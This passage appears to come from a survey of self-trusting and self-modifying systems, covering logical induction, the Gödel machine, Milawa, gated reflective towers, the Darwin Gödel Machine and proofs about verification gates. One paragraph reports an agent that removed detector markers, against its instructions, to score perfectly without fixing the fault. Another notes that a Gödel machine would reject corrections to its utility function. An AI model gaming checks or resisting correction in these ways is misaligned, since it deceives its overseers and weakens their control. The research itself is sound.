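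Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it may never be clear when it has settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) says that this makes them at least distantly plausible in the real world. The assumption that all the agents use the same oracle is harder to justify, since different oracles may answer the same question differently.

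### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, gives probabilities that a program can compute. It works like a market that, on each day n, sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 as its probability for every sentence φ. A separate process gradually lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. The prices must not allow any efficient trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept making a mistake that an efficient program could detect, a trader could exploit it, so such mistakes disappear in the long run. For example, if no efficient method predicts certain far-off digits of π, the market's probability that each of them is a 7 approaches 10%.

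Such a market can also price sentences about its own future prices. One result, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls "no expected net update", is that today's probability for φ is close to the average of the probabilities the market expects to give φ later. This result is weaker than trust, because a market could give φ a probability of 50% and expect to become certain of the wrong answer, whichever that is, and the average would still be 50%.

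The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let f(n) be a later day than n, computable in time polynomial in f(n). Let φₙ be sentences, pₙ probabilities and δₙ positive fractions, all computable in time polynomial in n. Let Wₙ be 0 if the later price P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, and let it rise in a straight line in between. Then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Wₙ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Wₙ].

Here Eₙ is the market's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if false. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to 0 as n grows. Roughly, conditional on the market later giving φₙ a probability above pₙ, its current probability for φₙ is at least about pₙ.

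Wₙ rises gradually because a sharp threshold would fail for sentences like W. Let φₙ be "the later price of φₙ is at most 30%". If the later price is above 30%, φₙ is false, so the market should not defer to that price. With the gradual threshold, a price just above 30% gets almost no weight, and prices for such sentences stay very close to 30%.

The theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day, because the errors disappear only in the limit. It also guarantees little about unlikely events, because if Eₙ[Wₙ] tends to 0, both sides of the inequality do too, whatever the market would believe if the event happened. An agent that wants to know whether a rare kind of successor is safe may face this problem. Logical induction also requires an enormous amount of computation, and a comment below Payor's essay describes it as computable but not practical.

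Trusting later beliefs is also easier than trusting later actions. There is a tiling theorem for an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between two actions at every step. In the limit, the agent expects its own choices over the next k steps to do at least as well as any sequence of actions that an efficient program could fix without looking at the agent's prices. This is trust in the sense used by Demski and colleagues, since the agent has no wish to replace its later choices with such a sequence. The theorem has three main restrictions:

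- The number k has to stay fixed. Each extra step adds an error that disappears only eventually, so if k grew over time, there might be no day on which all the errors were small.
- The alternatives cannot respond to what happens. The theorem does not cover a successor that is as complex as the agent and observes its surroundings.
- The agent must expect as much from "whatever I will choose" as from the particular action that looks best, even if something else had chosen its last few actions. An environment that predicts the agent's choice and penalises exactly that choice violates this assumption.

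A logical inductor is also poor at estimating the results of actions it never takes, because it gets no evidence about them. Rewriting its own code is likely to be one of these actions.

### The alternatives compared

| Approach | Exact or approximate trust | Successors covered | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willard's theories | exact, but only in the theory's consistency | any number | proofs about weak arithmetics |
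| Weaver's assertibility | exact, but never leads from "assertible" to "true" | an endless line, with non-standard constants | proofs, with one step assumed |
| Artemov's scheme | exact, for one finished proof at a time | none in advance | a selector proof in PA |
| Payor's definition | exact, but only that a proof exists | any number with a suitable acceptance rule | a worked example in logic |
| Probabilistic truth | approximate, to within any error | no theorem | an existence proof without an algorithm |
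| Reflective oracles | exact except when a probability equals the threshold | agents that share the oracle | guesses that settle in the limit, for some oracles |
| Logical induction | approximate, and only in the limit | later beliefs; actions for a fixed number of steps | an algorithm too slow to use |

None of these works describes a self-modifying agent that someone has built. The work with levels has not produced such an agent either, but it has produced working software in Nuprl and HOL4.

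## Systems that may change themselves only with a proof (1982 to 2026)

Programs that change themselves are easy to build if nobody requires a proof that the changes are safe. Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a programming language based on the idea of self-modification, in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). Later designs added a checker that accepts a change only if it comes with the required evidence.

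### A tower of interpreters

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. As *3-lisp* explains, a program in 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp, runs on an interpreter written in 3-Lisp, which runs on another such interpreter, and so on without end. A real computer builds only the levels that the program reaches. An ordinary function runs at the same level as the code that calls it, but a reflective function runs one level higher, inside the interpreter that was running that code. There it can read the code and its variables as data and change how the interpreter continues.

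The 3-Lisp tower looks like the sequence U₀ : U₁ : U₂ : …, but its levels have a different purpose. Universe levels restrict what a user may write, while 3-Lisp's levels give a program access to the interpreter that runs it. The language does not limit what the program does there.

*The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) described such towers without using reflection, so the behaviour of these languages can be stated precisely. Proving things about their programs was harder, for two reasons given in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026).

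The first is the conflict between quotation and equality, which Nuprl's designers also faced. If a function can read its input as text, replacing an expression with an equal one may change the result. Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that in one small language of this kind, two expressions are interchangeable in every program only if they are identical except for the names of their bound variables, which leaves almost no useful equations.

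The second reason is that the meaning of a program can change while it runs. In such a language, the rule for applying a function to its inputs is itself data, so a proof that (+ 1 2) gives 3 holds only until another part of the program changes that rule.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its initial code has two parts. One deals with the environment by any ordinary method. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe:

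- how each instruction changes the machine's memory, and what it costs;
- the machine's initial code;
- what its builders know about the environment, for example a set of probability distributions that includes the true one;
- the utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards.

The searcher produces pairs, each containing a program, called switchprog, and a proof. The machine runs switchprog if the proof ends in a "target theorem", which states that running switchprog at a certain time t has a higher expected utility than continuing with the present code. The theorem mentions t because the machine's situation changes while it checks the proof and makes the switch.

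Keeping the present code includes continuing to search, so the utility of keeping it already reflects any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber concludes that making a proved rewrite is better than waiting for another one. He adds that a proof of a target theorem also covers all the later rewrites that the new code will make, so all the "meta-levels" collapse into one.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Consistency is enough if a finite calculation could settle whether switching is better than waiting. Otherwise, everything the axioms prove about utility must also be true.

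Löb's theorem bears on the collapse of the levels. Suppose a rewrite leaves the machine with a proof searcher, so the new version will rewrite itself again whenever it proves that doing so is useful. To show that the new version is good, the machine has to infer that those later rewrites will be useful from the fact that they will be proved useful, which is reflection for its own axioms. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding the same rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, so even this example may need reflection.

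Fallenstein and Soares compare the Gödel machine with their own agent, which takes a default action unless its suggester proves that another action is at least as good. The two designs become essentially the same if the default is to keep using the suggester at later steps. Fallenstein and Soares warn that it will then be very difficult for the suggester to prove anything, because the value of the default also depends on what the agent will later prove.

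Some rewrites avoid the Löbian obstacle. Suppose that pressing a lever repeatedly earns the highest possible reward. A program that only presses the lever never rewrites itself, so the machine can calculate the program's reward, and no alternative can earn more. According to Schmidhuber, the machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The obstacle affects rewrites that leave the machine able to rewrite itself again, and continued self-improvement depends on those.

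Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove, but argues that people could not do much about those either. The Löbian case is an exception, because people who believe the axioms can see that a faster copy of the machine would be an improvement, although the machine cannot prove it.

### A prover that replaces its own checker

Milawa, which Jared Davis wrote for his 2009 doctorate at the University of Texas, does replace part of itself on the strength of a proof. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe how. The kernel, 1,700 lines of Lisp, starts with a proof checker that accepts only primitive steps. Call it C₁. A command named `switch` replaces the current checker with a new one, C, if the current checker has accepted a proof of the "fidelity claim" for C:

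*For every x and φ, if C accepts x as a proof of φ, then there is a p that C₁ accepts as a proof of φ.*

For example, the second checker lets a user go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step. C₁ has no such rule, but the user can derive "B or A" from "A or B" and the axiom "not A, or A" with a primitive rule called cut. Davis wrote a function that turns any primitive proof of "A or B" into a primitive proof of "B or A", and proved that it always works. The kernel never has to run this function because, as Moore emphasises in *Milawa*, the long proof need only exist.

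Davis repeated this until he had eleven levels, the last of which accepts whole sequences of automated proof steps. The table compares versions of one moderately difficult proof that he wrote out for different levels. Proof sizes are in millions of memory pairs, the units from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | What the checker newly accepts | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
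| 1 | primitive steps only | construction failed after using 25 GB | none |
| 2 | basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 seconds |
| 3 | rules for equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 seconds |
| 7 | full splitting into cases | 222 | 1,874 seconds |
| 9 | replacement of terms by equal terms | 129 | 440 seconds |
| 11 | all remaining automated steps | 27 | 163 seconds |

The first switch was the hardest, because its proof could use only primitive steps. It took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes.

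### Why the fidelity claim is provable, and what it forbids

Let □φ mean that C₁ accepts some proof of φ, and let □′φ mean that C does. The fidelity claim is then

□′φ → □φ.

Nothing in the claim leads from □φ to φ, so Löb's theorem does not apply. If C is a copy of C₁, the claim becomes □φ → □φ, which is trivial, so Milawa can accept a copy of its own checker. The right-hand side refers to C₁ at every switch, so the checkers do not get weaker along the chain, and the chain need not end.

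After a switch, the kernel treats everything C accepts as a theorem. It in effect goes from □φ to φ, as Nuprl's reflection rule does, and this is safe under the same condition, that a proof exists whenever the logic proves that one does. A consistent logic that wrongly proved □⊥ could also prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything. Milawa cannot rule this out by itself. Davis's dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, relies on people to read the first checker, which is simple enough for ordinary review. The HOL4 proof that Milawa is sound relies on a stronger logic.

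The claim rules out any checker that proves more than C₁ can. Let T be Milawa's logic. If a new checker accepted Con(T) as an axiom, its user would have to prove □Con(T) in T. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem can itself be proved in T, so T would then also prove □⊥, which it cannot do if its theorems are true. Milawa's levels therefore differ in speed and convenience but have the same strength, whereas each of the theories T(0), T(1), T(2), … proves more than the one before.

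An agent could use a similar rule that requires a proof that its successor acts only when the original theory proves the action good. This is a weaker requirement than a proof that the successor's actions are good. Such an agent could have any number of successors that reason faster, but none could act on a conclusion that the original theory can't prove. The rule also doesn't guarantee that a successor will be useful. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejects every proof would be safe to install.

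### Amin's gated tower

Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, returned to reflective towers in an invited paper for LICS 2026, a conference on logic in computer science. She argues that researchers could not prove properties of such languages because checking was impractical, but that proof checkers are now becoming practical for large systems and language models can propose changes together with proofs. Her design has three components.

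- The **substrate** is the system that changes.
- The **gate** is a small, trusted, mechanical check on each change.
- The **proposer** supplies a change and the evidence for it. It can be a person, a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it.

In her main example, the substrate is a tower of interpreters modelled on Black, Kenichi Asai's successor to 3-Lisp. Each level has a memory cell called `base-apply`, which holds the rule for applying functions in the level below. Normally (2 3 4) has no value, because 2 is not a function. A user wants a number in the function position to mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) is 2·3·4.

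1. The user's program, at level 0, contains a command to put a new rule, `multn`, into `base-apply`. The prefix `em` sends the command to level 1.
2. The proposer attaches a proof, written in Lean, that the new rule is a conservative extension of the old one. Roughly, this means that every expression that had a value before still has the same value. (If the value is a function, the proof has to relate the old function to the new one through the variables each of them uses.)
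3. The gate between levels 0 and 1 looks up its policy, which demands such a proof, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.
4. The gate admits the change. From then on (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, and (+ 1 2) is still 3.

Suppose the proposer tries to wrap the old rule in one that doubles every numerical result, so that (+ 1 2) gives 6. The new rule is not a conservative extension, so no valid proof exists, and the kernel rejects the proposal before it reaches the running system.

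Conservative extensions compose, meaning that if the second rule preserves all the values of the first, and the third preserves all those of the second, then the third also preserves those of the first. A user who has proved that a program returns 3 can therefore keep that theorem through any number of admitted changes, which was impossible in 3-Lisp. However, a theorem that a program has no value may stop being true. For example, a program that relied on (2 3 4) to stop with an error would behave differently after the change.

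### What stays fixed at the top

A program can also change the policy of the gate between levels 0 and 1, which is stored at level 1. That change has to pass the gate between levels 1 and 2, whose policy is stored at level 2, and so on. No gate controls changes to its own policy, which is the same precaution as not letting a universe contain itself.

The guarantee at level 0 therefore depends on the policies above it. Suppose the policy at level 2 allowed someone to replace the policy at level 1 with one that admits everything. They could then add the doubling rule in two steps, each allowed by the policy in force at the time. To prevent this, somebody has to choose suitable policies for all the levels in advance, or fix the policy at some level permanently.

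The Lean kernel also stays the same. Amin describes it as independent of the tower, and it is the one component that everything else depends on. The tower never has to prove that Lean is sound, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it also cannot replace Lean with a stronger system. The self-replacing operating system of 2015 was designed to allow such replacements, but it required nested cardinals. A fixed kernel must also be free of bugs like the ones people found in Lean in July 2026.

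Amin lists the theory of such systems as open, including which equations still hold after gated changes, how repeated reflection affects what one can prove, and which combinations of substrate and gate cannot work.

### Tests instead of proofs

The best-known recent descendant of the Gödel machine uses benchmark tests instead of proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive, has them modify their own code, tests the results on coding benchmarks, and adds new agents to the archive. The rationale is that modifying an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself. The system cannot change the procedure that maintains the archive and picks agents from it.

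The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Another experiment tried to stop agents from reporting the results of tools they had not run, using a detector that looked for special markers in the agents' records. One agent gamed this test by removing the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score without fixing the underlying fault.

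Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's group built programs that tested changes to themselves and periodically undid any that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. Schmidhuber regarded the Gödel machine as more powerful in theory because it could use a proof to predict a result that would take too long to test.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several systems related to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley–Gödel Machine scores an agent by the performance of all its descendants, which is closer to Schmidhuber's criterion than the agent's own score is. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

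### What no gate can do

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit on all such gates, whether they use tests or proofs. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. No gate that always reaches a decision can be both. For the proof, let a program's score be 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The present program p outputs 0. The candidate q contains the gate's code and, by a standard theorem about self-reference, its own code. It works out what the gate will decide about replacing p with q, and does the opposite of what would justify the decision:

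- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement.

A gate that requires proofs can tolerate the second outcome, in which it remains sound but misses q. The same limit applies to a gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time.

Both properties are possible if the gate runs each of finitely many candidates for a fixed number of steps and scores only what happens in those steps. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which each change raises this limited score while the true score falls. Benchmarks are limited in the same way, so a rising benchmark score does not guarantee that a self-modifying agent is improving.

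In June 2026, a paper from Spain drew a more sweeping conclusion. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety. The central theorem concerns a computable function N that takes any program and returns its next version. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether N preserves its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. The theorem makes several assumptions:

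- N turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions, however different their code is.
- A program that never produces any output is unsafe, and so is its next version.

The third assumption is odd, since a program that does nothing will never overwrite a protected file, but the proof doesn't need it. It needs only one function whose status N preserves and another whose status N changes. The second assumption is a real restriction, because programs that inspect their own code may treat two programs differently even if both compute the same function. The first assumption matters most, because a gate exists to block changes that make a safe program unsafe, and if it succeeds, the theorem does not apply.

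Gumbau Mezquita also infers that even if the present version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. The paper's own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the next version of any program gives no output for any input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right. The hard question in this example is whether the present version is safe.

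Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor weaker than the system will miss some violations, while an equally capable one needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. The claim about weaker supervisors assumes that they see only what the system does on a limited set of inputs. But a proof checker can be much simpler than the system and still verify a statement about all inputs, as Milawa's first checker did for the more powerful one that replaced it. Each time Milawa later changed what its checker accepts, it first had a proof that the new checker would accept only provable formulas.

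Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem fails if a system may make only certain permitted changes. A system that must supply a proof before each action is also easy to check, but it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Moser and colleagues' theorem similarly implies that a reliable gate will reject some good changes. How many it rejects in practice depends on the system, and neither paper determines this.

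### What a proof leaves out

Milawa and Amin's tower each have a one-line specification. Milawa must accept only provable formulas, and Amin's tower must preserve all existing values. Nobody has a comparable formula for what people want from an agent built on a neural network, such as good medical advice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) noted that AI had succeeded by moving away from logic towards statistical learning, which works from examples and does not need such a formula. If the agent's builders write one anyway and get it wrong, a gate can make the mistake permanent. A Gödel machine may change its utility function only if the change is better according to the old one, so it would normally reject a correction. Amin's policy would also reject a correction to a faulty interpreter, because a rule that changed the value of (+ 1 2) from 4 to 3 would not be a conservative extension.

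A proof about an agent's actions also needs axioms about the world. The Gödel machine's axioms may specify only that the environment follows one of a given set of probability distributions, but if that set omits the true distribution, a valid proof can recommend a harmful rewrite. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that even measuring correlations between actions and observations requires assuming that the agent's memory is reliable. Provers depend on physical assumptions too. Davis and Myreen say that whether a physical processor follows its instruction set is a question for an inexact science. Schmidhuber thought that a realistic Gödel machine would have to allow for errors in its hardware, and its theorems would then hold only with some probability.

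The neural network can remain unverified if it only makes proposals, as in Amin's design, but the proof then covers just the part of the agent behind the gate. If the network also chooses the agent's everyday actions, or if further training changes it, those actions and changes need their own gate, with a matching specification and model of the world.

The network would also have a good deal of influence even if every change had to pass the gate, because many different changes can satisfy the same policy and the network chooses which ones to propose. The expression (2 3 4) had no value to preserve, so a rule that adds the numbers and returns 9 could pass Amin's gate just as easily as the one that multiplies them and returns 24.
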